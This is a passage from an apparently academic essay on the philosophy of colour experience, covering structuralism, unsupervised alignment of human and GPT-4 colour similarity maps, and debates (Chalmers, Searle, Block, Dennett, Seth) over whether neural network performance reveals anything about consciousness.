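Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, distinguish the claim that quality spaces exist from structuralism. Someone can accept that red looks more like orange than like blue, and use this to study the brain, while denying that the similarity makes red what it is. Researchers also disagree about how much of the quality space a single experience involves. Hakwan Lau thinks that what it is like to see red includes how red compares with colours the person isn't seeing. Fleming and Shea compare this with the blue dot on a phone map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. On Lau's view, a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not see it as having any particular colour. The more modest alternative is that people experience only the relations among the colours in front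 of them.

Structuralists such as Sascha Benjamin Fink, Holger Lyre, Lukas Kob, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Lau expect to find the same map in the brain. If blue looks more like purple than like orange, the pattern of nerve activity for blue should be closer to the pattern for purple. Their standard example is a 2009 scanning study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger. A program could identify the colour a person was seeing from activity in either V1, the first visual area of the cortex, or V4, a later one. But the patterns in V4 fitted the colour ring best. Fink, Kob and Lyre suggest using this kind of fit to narrow down which activity gives colour experience its content.

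### Could one person's red be another's green?

The map bears on an old puzzle. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, Allen recalls Locke's version, in which a tomato looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both people learned the word "red" from things like tomatoes, so both call tomatoes red, and ordinary conversation would not reveal the difference.

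Similarity judgements might reveal that a person's colours are swapped, because the colour space is lopsided. If it were a perfect ring, with evenly spaced hues of equal brightness, turning it over so that red and green changed places would leave all the distances the same, and a person with swapped colours would give the same ratings as everyone else. But vivid yellows are brighter than vivid blues, so someone with yellow and blue swapped should find a lemon darker than a cornflower, and people don't. A swap of red and green would be harder to detect because vivid reds and greens differ less in brightness, so the test would have to rely on smaller irregularities.

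Structuralists need these irregularities to distinguish the hues from one another. In a perfect ring, red and green would have the same pattern of relations to the other hues. If such patterns define experiences, red and green would then be the same experience, which they are not.

The irregularities don't solve the puzzle, because we can still suppose that somebody has experiences unlike anyone else's, arranged in the same lopsided pattern. A structuralist will reply that this supposition is empty, because an experience with all the relations of red is an experience of red. Allen thinks two people could share the whole structure and still see different colours. Ratings can't settle the disagreement, since both sides expect the two people to give the same ones.

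### Matching colours without their names

Similarity ratings can at least show whether two people share the structure. Comparisons of two people's colour maps usually pair one person's red with the other's from the start, which assumes part of what is in question. Unsupervised alignment ignores the labels and matches items only by how similar they are to the other items in their own map.

Suppose Anna rates how different three colours look, from 0 for very similar to 7 for very different. She gives red and orange a 1, red and blue a 4, and orange and blue a 6. Ben rates the same colours, but his are labelled only X, Y and Z. He gives X and Z a 2, X and Y a 5, and Y and Z a 6. There are six ways to pair Ben's letters with Anna's colours. For each pairing, we can square the difference between each of Anna's ratings and Ben's corresponding rating, then add up the squares.

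| Anna's red | Anna's orange | Anna's blue | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Z | Y | 2 |
| Z | X | Y | 6 |
| X | Y | Z | 20 |
| Z | Y | X | 30 |
| Y | X | Z | 36 |
| Y | Z | X | 42 |

The first pairing fits best. Researchers look up which colours the letters stood for only after finding the best fit. If X was red, Z orange and Y blue, the method has matched each colour with itself. If X was blue, then blue has the place in Ben's map that red has in Anna's. The method can't always single out one pairing. If both people had put red and orange equally far from blue, swapping red and orange would not have changed the total, just as turning over a perfect ring doesn't change the distances between its points.

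Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, did this with 93 colours. That is far too many for anyone to try every pairing, so they used a technique called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which lets a colour divide its match among several partners. It looks for the weights Γ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub> Γ<sub>jl</sub>

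Here D<sub>ij</sub> is the difference between colours i and j in one map, D′<sub>kl</sub> is the difference between colours k and l in the other, and Γ<sub>ik</sub> is the weight on pairing i with k. The calculation is the same as for Anna and Ben, except that a pairing can now be partial. The search can get stuck on a solution that no small change improves, so the researchers repeat it hundreds of times from random starting points and keep the best result.

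They found that the maps of groups of people with typical colour vision aligned with one another, with red matched to the same red or a similar one. The map of people with red-green colour blindness did not align with the typical map. Because these maps are averages over groups, they could hide an individual whose colour experience is inverted. In the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025), Masafumi Oizumi, who led the work with Tsuchiya, cautions that the team had not aligned the maps of individuals and so could say nothing about differences between them.

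### GPT-4 and the colour-blind

The team had also tried the method on language models. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) took the averaged similarity ratings of colour pairs from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs on the same scale. The models received the colours only as text codes such as FF0000, a bright red, in which three pairs of characters give the amounts of red, green and blue light.

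The researchers added two simple colour models for comparison. RGB measures the distance between the amounts of light directly. LAB is a standard model that colour scientists designed so that distances are closer to the differences people see. The table compares each map with that of the colour-typical group. A colour is matched correctly when its most heavily weighted partner is the same colour, so guessing would be right for one in 93, or 1.08%.

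| Compared with the colour-typical group | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Colour-blind group | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |

GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colours and LAB only four, although their correlations are close. Matching counts a near miss on a neighbouring shade the same as confusing red with green, and many of GPT-3.5's misses were near ones. It also depends on the sizes of the differences between colours, whereas the correlation that Kawakita and colleagues used depends only on their order. The distance formula they used for LAB was designed for small colour differences, which may partly explain why LAB did so badly on a set that covers the whole range. The match counts therefore don't measure how much more humanlike GPT-4 is than LAB, but GPT-4 did reproduce fine detail in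 the human map that neither simple model captured.

GPT-4 probably got that detail from people. Its training data included a vast amount of writing by people who see colours, and may also have included pictures. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that language picks up the structure of its speakers' experience and then helps to make their inner representations more alike. It cites a finding that Russian speakers, who have separate basic words for light and dark blue, tell such shades apart faster than English speakers do.

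Words don't always carry this much detail. When *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the same method to materials, people's visual judgements and verbal descriptions aligned by broad category but not item by item. People also don't seem to get most of their colour structure from words. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Japanese children aged 3 to 12 and Chinese children aged 6 to 8 had colour structures close to those of adults, even though children's understanding and use of colour names change a good deal over those years. If so, a person and a language model can acquire nearly the same colour structure in very different ways.

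GPT-4 fits the colour map of people with typical vision far better than colour-blind people do. Yet colour-blind people see colours, if fewer of them, while GPT-4 had only text codes and we have no independent reason to think it sees anything. This is awkward for anyone who takes a shared structure as a sign of shared experience.

Structuralists can accept the result for colour-blind people. They would expect colour-blind people to have different colour experiences, and the poor alignment is evidence that they do. GPT-4's matching ratings are a problem for them. They could reply that structure determines which experience a subject has, if it has any, and that something else determines whether it has any. Allen likewise denies that matching ratings mean a language model must have colour experience. This reply is reasonable, but structuralism then leaves a large part of the nature of experience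 unexplained.

Kawakita and colleagues are more cautious. Moharramipour and Lau wrote an open review of the team's study of people. *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023 by Moharramipour & Lau* says that the team treats matching similarity relations as necessary for two experiences to be the same, but does not assume they are sufficient. The team also toned down its philosophical claims. The abstract of an earlier version, Kawakita's *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, had said that one typical person's red "is indeed" another's, from a structural perspective. By 2025 the team called the two reds "relationally equivalent".

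On this reading, failures to match are more informative than successes. A mismatch is evidence that two groups' experiences differ, as long as the ratings reflect how the colours look and not just how people use the scale, while a match only leaves open the possibility that they are the same. So the colour-blind result is the more interesting of the two, and GPT-4's 91.4% shows very little about experience.

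The reply also gives up the claim that having all the same relations is enough for having the same experience. A thoroughgoing structuralist would want to keep that claim, because it follows from the view that relations define an experience. In Fleming and Shea's terms, Kawakita and colleagues defend structuralism as a method, not as a claim about what experience is. A committed structuralist could answer that 93 colours cover only a fragment of red's relations, which extend to warmth, sounds and everything else a person can feel, and that perhaps only the complete set defines it. That may be so, but nobody has measured the complete set, so the present experiments cannot test this form of the view.

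### A structure that the system uses

Another response to the GPT-4 result asks where the structure is and what it does. Kawakita and colleagues compared GPT-4's colour ratings with people's but could not examine the model's internal states, and they say it remains unclear whether the model represents colours as people do.

Paßler and Doerig think a matching structure inside a system would still not be enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, though nothing uses the trail as a picture of him. Brains are so complicated that some of their patterns will resemble a colour ring by chance. To rule out such chance resemblances, Paßler and Doerig set four conditions that a neural structure must meet to count as a basis for what someone experiences.

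The first condition, sensitivity, is that changes in the structure must make some difference to later processing. The physical layout of nerve cells fails this condition, because if a surgeon could move a cell while keeping all its connections, the rest of the brain would carry on as before. The second condition, organisation, is that the difference must be systematic, so that small changes have small effects and large changes have large ones. Paul Revere's lanterns, one for an attack by land and two for an attack by sea, don't meet this condition, because nothing about the sea makes it more like two than one. A lantern that shone more brightly for a larger approaching army would meet it.

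Exploitation requires later processing to use the relations between the states, not just the individual states. Suppose a brain area responds to blue with strong activity in its "blue" cells and weaker activity in its "purple" cells. A researcher with a scanner can see from this that blue and purple are similar. But if the next stage uses only the strongest signal, orange becomes as different from red as it is from blue. Some researchers have proposed that the brain reads out colour this way. If they are right, V4 may not be the basis of colour experience, however well it fits the ring.

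The last condition, contextualisation, concerns what the structure is about. Colours vary along two scales, from red to green and from blue to yellow. Emotions also vary along two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. A two-dimensional map could represent either, and only its connections to the rest of the system determine which one it represents.

Researchers can apply these conditions to networks as well as brains. A network that identifies objects may have a neat colour map in a middle layer, but if it passes on only its top label, nothing after the label can use the map. But meeting all four conditions doesn't seem to be enough for experience. A paint shop's computer can measure a sample, calculate how far its colour is from that of every paint in stock, and recommend the nearest. It uses the relations between colours to guide what it does, but few people would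 say that it sees them. Paßler and Doerig set out to say which neural structures could account for people's reports, and this example isn't an objection to that, but it does mean that their conditions can't tell us which machines, if any, have experiences.

### Structure comes too cheaply

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for the idea that science tells us only about the structure of the world. Saying that some things stand in relations with a certain structure tells us almost nothing, because any collection with enough members has relations with that structure. Johannes Kleiner argued in 2025 that the same problem threatens structuralism about experience, as Hendren, Grasso and colleagues note in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026).

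We could pair each of 93 coins with one of the colours in the study, and define the distance between two coins as the average rating that people gave to their two colours. The coins would then have the structure of human colour experience, and would align with it better than GPT-4 does. This is cheating, because the distance has nothing to do with the coins. But to explain why it is cheating, we have to say which relations count, and we can't work that out from a description of the structure alone.

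The same difficulty arises for experience. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) shows that an earlier test for whether a structure belongs to experience admits incompatible structures and arbitrarily redefined ones. For example, we could assign each colour an arbitrary number and multiply the distance between two colours by the sum of their numbers. The result is mathematically valid, but nobody experiences it. The paper instead requires that some aspect of experience correspond to the structure.

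Each way of solving Newman's problem adds something to structure. We could count only relations of felt similarity, but that relies on the notion of feeling that structuralism was meant to explain. Paßler and Doerig count only relations that a system uses, which excludes the coins and brings structuralism close to functionalism. *Differential Functionalism* similarly builds its structure from how strongly the parts of a system would respond to one another.

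Hendren and colleagues favour integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with the cause-and-effect structure of the physical system that has it. On this theory, red has an inner structure, which explains its similarity to orange. The theory would solve Newman's problem if its proponents could specify that structure. So far they have described the structure of spatial experience in more detail than that of colour experience, and Hendren and colleagues call their account of colour a placeholder. The theory also counts inactive cells as part of the structure. Paßler and Doerig object that, on this theory, changing these cells could change a person's experience without affecting what the person reports.

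I don't see how pure structuralism can answer the coin example. Views that add use or causes are more defensible, but their proponents have to justify the addition, which returns them to the older debate over whether experience could consist entirely in what a system does.

### Why experience is hard to put into words

The idea that structure leaves something out is appealing partly because people can't fully describe what they see. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, argue that ordinary facts about networks can explain this. They treat the richness of an experience as the amount of information in it, and its ineffability as the information lost on the way to a report.

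Suppose a woman is equally likely to see any of eight shades, four of them red and four blue. It takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which one she saw, so the shade carries three bits of information. If she says only "red", a listener needs two more questions, so her report leaves out two of the three bits. In the notation of information theory, the richness of the experience S is H(S) = 3 bits, and the loss, which is what remains unknown about S given her message M, is H(S|M) = 2 bits.

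Ji and colleagues think much of the loss happens before anyone speaks. Networks whose activity feeds back into itself often settle into stable states called attractors, as a marble dropped into an egg box settles in one of the hollows. In a 2013 experiment, David Sussillo and Omri Barak trained such a network to remember whether the latest signal on each of three channels was positive or negative. It developed eight attractors, one for each combination. Many paths lead to the same attractor, so the final state contains less information than the path to it.

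On one leading theory of consciousness, the rest of the brain can use a state only if it lasts for about a tenth of a second. Speech and memory would then have access to the hollow where the marble came to rest but not to its route. Words discard still more. "A fat cat", for example, leaves out the cat's colour and pose. The account also proposes that people say their experience goes beyond their words because the brain can estimate and report how much it has lost.

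Ji and colleagues extend the account to communication between people. They measure information by the length of the shortest computer program that could reconstruct Alice's experience from what she tells Bob. The more alike their brains are, the more of this reconstruction Bob's brain can do. Ji and colleagues prove that the upper limit on what Bob misses rises with the difference between the two brains. Because this is only an upper limit, very different people may still understand each other well.

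They apply this to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something, and Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. Ji and colleagues reply that knowing how a brain responds to red doesn't give Mary a brain that responds that way. She gains something closer to an ability than to a new fact, which explains why no lecture could have given it to her. Someone who shares Jackson's intuition will say that this reply doesn't explain why the new response feels like anything, and Ji and colleagues allow that their model may not settle every such question.

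The model assumes that experience is a function of brain activity. It places experience in the chain from input to report and calculates how much information is lost at the steps around it. The calculations would be the same if a state that nobody felt took the place of experience. The five-pixel network at the start lost information in this sense, because two different rows both ended at 1, but it would be odd to say that it had an experience it couldn't fully describe. Information loss may therefore explain why creatures with experiences can't fully describe them, but it isn't evidence that a network has experiences.

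The model also leaves open whether people experience more than they can report. In a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, people who glimpsed an array of letters could name only about four, though many more had briefly registered. Ji and colleagues allow that people may consciously see the whole array before the network settles into a stable state, or that they may experience only the final state. If the second is right, no information is lost between experience and memory, but some is lost when people put the memory into words. Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024) note in *More than words* that both sides have data, much of it indirect.

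The evidence stays indirect because, as *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) points out, researchers would have no grounds for calling a state conscious if it had no effect on anything a person says or does.

Recent work also challenges the idea that richness is an amount of information. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) observes that the entropy of brain activity, roughly how varied and unpredictable it is, can be high both in experiences full of content and in states with almost none. This doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, who define richness over experiences rather than brain recordings, but it makes richness as they define it harder to measure. Their alternative measure, program length, is also problematic, because a screen of television static takes a far longer program to reproduce exactly than a plain drawing of a face does, yet is much duller to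 look at. They could reply that people experience only the general look of static and not every speck, but to show that, they would need a way to find out what is in an experience before people report it.

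## The argument that engineering success leaves the nature of experience open

GPT-4 matched the structure of human colour experience without giving anyone much reason to think it sees colours. Some philosophers had argued long before deep learning that the same is true of abilities, and that a system can do what perceivers do while the nature of experience remains an open question. Applied to a network that recognises chairs, the argument has three steps:

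1. The network shows that a physical system can perform a perceptual function, such as picking out the photographs that contain a chair.
2. Explaining how a system performs a function does not entail that there is anything it is like to perform it.
3. So the network leaves open what the experience of seeing a chair is.

Engineers have established the first step, and most of the disagreement is about the second. The conclusion concerns only what follows from the network's success, so people who accept it may still believe, for other reasons, that experience is a brain process or a functional state.

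### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known defence of the second step in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), which separates the "easy" problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems concern abilities, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting on one's own states and focusing attention. To explain an ability, researchers only have to specify a mechanism that produces it. The hard problem is to explain why any of this comes with experience, for example why there is a sensation of vivid red when an eye and a brain sort light by wavelength.

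Chalmers contrasts explaining experience with explaining genes. Someone might accept that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complain that nobody has explained how it is a gene. This person would be confused, because storing and passing on that information is all it takes to be a gene. But someone who accepts a complete account of how the brain discriminates colours, and still asks why doing so feels like anything, doesn't seem confused. Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" in 1983 for this gap between functions and experience.

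Chalmers's list of easy problems begins with the ability to discriminate and categorise stimuli. He guessed that getting the details right would take a century or two. AlexNet, which arrived seventeen years later, is a mechanism that categorises things, although it doesn't explain how brains do so. This progress doesn't weaken his argument, since he had already granted that mechanisms could explain the functions. Greater accuracy also doesn't help to close the gap between explaining those functions and explaining experience.

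Chalmers applies the same test to scientific theories of consciousness. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that the basis of consciousness is a rhythm of 35 to 75 cycles a second in the cortex. The rhythm might bind together information about each object, so that when someone sees a red square and a green circle, the brain matches each color to the right shape. Chalmers says that if Crick and Koch were right, they would have explained binding, but not why it comes with experience.

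Chalmers accepts that machines could have experiences. He proposes to treat experience as a basic feature of the world, like mass or electric charge, with laws that connect it to physical processes. One of his proposed laws is that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences (Ma and Kanai, 2026, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*). A silicon duplicate of a person would then see red just as the person does. This is consistent with the second step because it would follow from an extra law of nature, and nobody could deduce it from a description of the functions.

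Many materialists also accept the second step. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, calls them type-B materialists. They agree that the idea of experience differs from the idea of any function, but they think science could discover that the two ideas refer to the same thing. Similarly, a reader could know a lot about Mark Twain without being able to deduce anything about Samuel Clemens, though they were the same man. Chalmers objects that we couldn't derive such an identity from physics and would have to accept it as a basic principle. Even if this objection fails, type-B materialists need evidence for the identity other than the network's performance. Once they have that evidence, they could learn a lot from results about networks.

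### Rain, milk and arithmetic

John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1980 with a different argument, against the idea that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. To people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese.

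Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, so that it could perceive what it talked about. He replied that he could sit inside the robot too. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the robot's legs, without his knowing it. He would follow the rules as before and have no idea what the robot was looking at. Others replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand or see even if he doesn't. They have a point, since no single nerve cell in a person's brain sees anything either.

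Searle thought his opponents were confusing simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. He didn't deny that machines could think, because he regarded brains as machines. But he thought a machine would need the causal powers of a brain to think, and that whether other materials could supply them was a question for science.

The rainstorm comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a simulated calculator really does add, and a network that sorts photographs really sorts them. We need to know whether experience is more like rain or addition. The philosopher Ned Block drew this distinction on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026. A computer can carry out the computations that describe freezing without anything freezing, whereas a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block thinks we don't yet know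 which of these consciousness resembles. His conclusion is weaker than Searle's but better supported, and it is enough for the argument about networks.

Searle later argued that computation exists only relative to an observer's interpretation. Ma and Kanai cite a recent example from Lerchner, in which one changing voltage can be read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as stock-market prices, depending on the code an observer picks. A person's headache doesn't depend on how an observer interprets it, so if computation did, headaches couldn't be made of computation. Ma and Kanai accept that labels depend on an observer but deny that causes do. An engineer can decide to call a high voltage "1", but that decision doesn't make the transistor switch. Their remedy resembles the one for the 93 coins, which was to count only relations that make a difference within the system. It leaves computation as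 a possible basis for experience but doesn't close the explanatory gap, since they explicitly set the hard problem aside.

### A billion people with radios

Block had raised his own doubts about functionalism in 1978. In a passage quoted by Pautz and Stoljar in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, he imagines giving a billion people in China two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body. For an hour or so, the system could be functionally equivalent to a human being, but Block thought there was at least a prima facie doubt about whether it would have any experiences.

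Five people could do the five-pixel network's sums by hand. Four would each look at a different pair of neighbouring pixels, count the lit ones and subtract 1, and the fifth would call out the largest result. The group would sort the A rows from the B rows perfectly, but nobody would suppose that the group sees a pattern. Given enough time, a much larger crowd could do AlexNet's sums by hand and give the same labels.

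Functionalists can reply that intuitions about crowds are unreliable. We picture the individual people, who obviously don't share an experience, and find it hard to picture how they are organised. A brain would seem just as unlikely to have experiences if we could walk around inside it and watch the cells. This reply has some force, but it doesn't settle whether a billion people could together have an experience.

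But even functionalists who deny the second step in general shouldn't think that a chair recogniser shows what seeing is, because it plays so little of the role of seeing. They have to know what that role is before they can judge how much of it a network plays.

The same difficulty affects tests of more ambitious functionalist theories. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) takes consciousness to be a function that any computer capable of "second-order perception" could perform. Fitz proposes to let many small networks communicate inside a simulated world and see whether they develop a shared model of themselves. If they did, the experiment would show how self-models can arise, but it would not settle whether having one is enough for experience.

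### Whether life matters

On biological views, consciousness depends on something the networks may lack. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Seth argues that it depends on our nature as living organisms. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and holds that consciousness isn't primarily about doing. He thinks people tend to conflate the two partly because they see both in themselves.

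Much of Block's case is a reply to a thought experiment about replacing a person's brain cells one by one with silicon parts. Each part gives the same outputs as the original cell for the same inputs, so the person behaves as before. It seems strange that experience should fade while behaviour stays the same, and many people conclude that silicon could support experience too. Block has objected that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If experience depends on the material, it would change during the replacement, whether or not the person noticed.

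Seth doubts that the replacement is possible. Nerve cells signal partly with nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Neural networks imitate the electrical spikes that neurons use as signals, but a 2023 study found that some of these spikes also help protect the neurons from a build-up of harmful molecules. Engineers separate a program from the hardware so that it runs the same way on different machines. Evolution had no reason to do this, and Seth finds no such separation in the brain.

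Block's view differs slightly. He told Mindscape that the mechanism matters and not the material, so neurons that worked with different chemicals might do just as well. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about Block's latest paper, explains that he is interested in the "subcomputational" processes that carry out the brain's computations. These processes might themselves be computations, but Block answers that if we look at smaller and smaller scales, we eventually reach something that isn't a computation. He considers this biological view about as plausible as its rival, and says he doesn't have strong evidence for it.

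Critics ask which biological property matters and why. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, says that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, sorts these views into two kinds and finds neither entirely compelling. According to one, familiar types of computer can't achieve some crucial kind of functioning.

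Seth's examples mostly support a view of that sort. If silicon can't do what nitric oxide does in a brain, then brains do something that digital networks don't, and a functionalist who cares about fine detail could agree that this is what the networks are missing. The examples don't support the second step of the argument, that explaining a function leaves experience out, but they give an independent reason to accept the argument's conclusion, since a chair recogniser may not perform the functions that matter.

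The hard problem is equally hard for biology. Chalmers would ask why the processes that keep a cell alive, or any other physical processes, should feel like anything. Anyone who uses the explanatory gap to argue that computation isn't enough for experience must accept that the gap counts equally against metabolism.

### Dennett's vitalist

Daniel Dennett rejected the second step. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), he imagines a vitalist lecturing molecular biologists. The vitalist says that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life, and that the hard problem is life itself, because we can imagine something that did all those things but wasn't alive. Dennett replies that we can't, and that saying we can doesn't make it so. He thinks people who think they can imagine all the functions of consciousness without the experience are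 making the same mistake.

Another of his comparisons is closer to deep learning. Brain scientists once tended to treat vision like television, as if the eyes sent a picture to a screen in the head and understanding began there. A scientist who thought this way might explain how the picture reaches the screen and put off "perception" as a separate, harder problem. But visual analysis begins in the retina, and once researchers have explained every stage of it, no act of comprehension is left to explain.

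No layer of a deep network holds a finished picture for somebody to look at, yet the network can still detect a chair. So at least one apparent mystery about perception did disappear in the way Dennett describes.

Chalmers replies that both comparisons fail. Vitalists asked how mere matter could do such remarkable things, not why growth and reproduction were accompanied by life. He thinks Dennett had to make his vitalist up because real ones didn't ask that. With perception, both how the visual system works and what it is like to see needed explaining. The television theory was a mistake about how the system works, and correcting it left the experience unexplained.

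Dennett also appeals to introspection. When he considers his own consciousness, he finds things like delight, foreboding, an inability to keep more than a few items in mind, and being moved to tears by a memory. He takes these to be functions, or dispositions to perform them, and says that nothing is left if we subtract them. Chalmers objects that this list omits the most obvious items, such as the visual field itself. He adds an analogy from Gregg Rosenberg. If we took away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing significant would be left of how it looks, but it doesn't follow that colour is only hue, because colours also have brightness and saturation. Similarly, experience might be impossible without its functions and still be more than them.

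Chalmers has the stronger argument about analogies, because comparing experience to life can only persuade people who already think the two are alike. His own starting point is less secure. He says it is obvious to most people that something beyond the functions needs explaining, and reports that large majorities agree in informal surveys, even at Tufts, Dennett's university. But these surveys show only that the question seems open to people, and whether or not they are right, their conviction also needs explaining.

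### Explaining the conviction

Illusionists focus on this conviction. Illusionism, a term Block credits to Keith Frankish, is roughly the view that people have conscious states but are badly mistaken about what they are like. On this view, nobody has the private, indescribable inner qualities that people believe they have. Dennett (2018), in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, calls the hard problem "a chimera". He wants researchers to work out what happens once content reaches consciousness, and how the brain produces the conviction that there is something more.

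Chalmers is not an illusionist, but he takes the question seriously and calls it the meta-problem of consciousness. SelfAwarePatterns' *David Chalmers on the meta-problem of consciousness* (2019) describes this as the problem of why so many people think there is a hard problem, and notes that others, mostly illusionists, had been raising it for years.

Forming a judgement and reporting it are functions, so by Chalmers's own test this is an easy problem, and a model might help to solve it. Suppose an engineer adds a second unit to the five-pixel network to answer questions about what the network has detected. The unit receives only the final number, 1 or 0. It can report that 11000 and 00011 are the same and that 10100 is different, but it can't report how 10100 differs, because it never receives the sums of adjacent pixels. The most accurate answer it could give is that 10100 is simply different.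 People may be in a similar position with red and green, which would fit Ji and colleagues' account of information lost on the way to a report.

The toy network explains why a report would be short, but this falls far short of explaining why people write books about the mystery of consciousness. A chatbot that described its own experience as mysterious wouldn't explain this either, because it was trained on such books. A model that learned from pictures, sounds or its own movements, without any human talk about minds, would be more informative if it still came to treat some of its own states as beyond description.

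Even a complete model of the judgement would not satisfy those who hold that if it seems to someone that they are seeing vivid red, they are having an experience, whether or not anything red is there. Chalmers argues that scientists could discard the vital spirit because they had introduced it to explain other things, whereas experience is itself one of the things that need explaining. Illusionists answer that "seems" only means that the person is disposed to judge that they are seeing vivid red. Their opponents object that this leaves out the experience, but illusionists regard that objection as another example of the judgement they want to explain.

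Another rejoinder is that explaining a belief doesn't show it to be false. Scientists can explain why people believe there is a cup on the table, and the cup is part of the explanation. Illusionists can reply that, unlike the cup, experience might not be part of the explanation. If a model explained every judgement about experience without mentioning experience, people would make those judgements whether or not they were true, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were. This is a serious problem for Chalmers, who thinks experience is something over and above the physical processes that produce what he says about it. It is less of a problem for type-B materialists, who can say that experience is one of the causes in the model, described in different terms.

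By explaining what people believe about experience, research on the meta-problem could therefore count against some theories of what experience is, even though a system's ability to recognise chairs can't.

### What the argument covers

The argument blocks inferences from what a network can do to what experience is, but it doesn't show that experience and performance are unrelated. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras (2022) defend that stronger conclusion in *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence*. They point out that deep networks beat the best human Go players without, in their view, being aware of anything, and infer that intelligence and consciousness are independent and that machines have no experiences. But the example only works if the networks aren't conscious, which is part of what they set out to prove. Success at a task could be evidence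 of experience without guaranteeing it, as clouds are evidence of rain. How strong the evidence is depends on what experience is.

In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) build a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different theories of consciousness. For present-day language models, they get results from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories they favour and how they interpret the evidence. They present these figures to show how much the results depend on assumptions, not as an estimate. They also distinguish the hard problem from what they call the mapping problem, which is to find out which forms of organisation go with which experiences. Researchers can work on the mapping problem without first agreeing on what experience is.

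Facts about mechanism can also explain how things look. Block's favourite example comes from his colleague Marisa Carrasco, who found that paying attention to something makes it look slightly bigger. Each cell in the early visual system responds to a small area of the scene, and when a person attends to a spot, the areas of nearby cells shift towards it. More cells then cover the spot, which may be why things there look larger. This explanation presupposes that things look some way to the person, but given that, we learn something about experience that few people would have guessed.

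The argument does not defend the claim that no mechanism could ever do a certain thing. A philosopher might have held, for example, that only a conscious mind could recognise a chair from any angle. Now that networks can do this, the philosopher has to give up the claim or accept that the networks are conscious. Distinguishing function from experience doesn't avoid this choice, because the claim was about a function.

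Many puzzles about perception combine a question about mechanism with a question about experience. The puzzle about general ideas is mostly about mechanism. Locke and Hume both asked how the mind thinks in general terms, so the second step is no objection to Buckner's answer. His answer would fail only if networks don't do this or people do it differently. The argument applies only to the remaining question of whether there is anything it is like to have the general idea of a triangle, beyond the words and pictures that go with it.

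Perceptual constancy is more evenly divided. Constancy is the way things seem to keep their colour, size and shape while the light reaching the eye changes. Suppose white paper reflects 80% of the light that falls on it and coal reflects 5%. In sunlight of 10,000 units, the coal sends 500 units towards the eye. Indoors, under 200 units, the paper sends 160. The coal sends about three times as much light as the paper, but it looks black and the paper looks white.

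How a visual system tells paper from coal in both bright and dim light is a question about mechanism. Under the same light, paper reflects sixteen times as much light as coal, so a system that compares neighbouring surfaces can tell them apart whatever the brightness. Real scenes are harder because the light varies from place to place. A network that could work out the colours of surfaces in ordinary photographs would show one way to handle this variation, and the argument would be no reason to dismiss that result.

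Constancy also raises the question of what people experience when a white wall is half in shadow. The wall looks white all over, but the shaded half also looks darker. Researchers could use a network to show that one system can keep track of both the paint and the shadow, but they would still have to ask people whether both are part of how the wall looks. The argument concerns only why the wall looks any way at all, so it doesn't apply to either finding.

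The argument applies best to the redness of red, though it doesn't cover every part of that puzzle. Networks can help to explain how a system picks out ripe tomatoes. Chalmers himself thinks that an account of how the visual system discriminates colours could explain why red looks closer to orange than to blue, and a solution to the meta-problem might explain why people find red so hard to describe. Dennett thought that nothing would then be left to explain. If he was wrong, we still need to explain why red looks like anything to anyone, and making a network better at finding tomatoes doesn't explain that.

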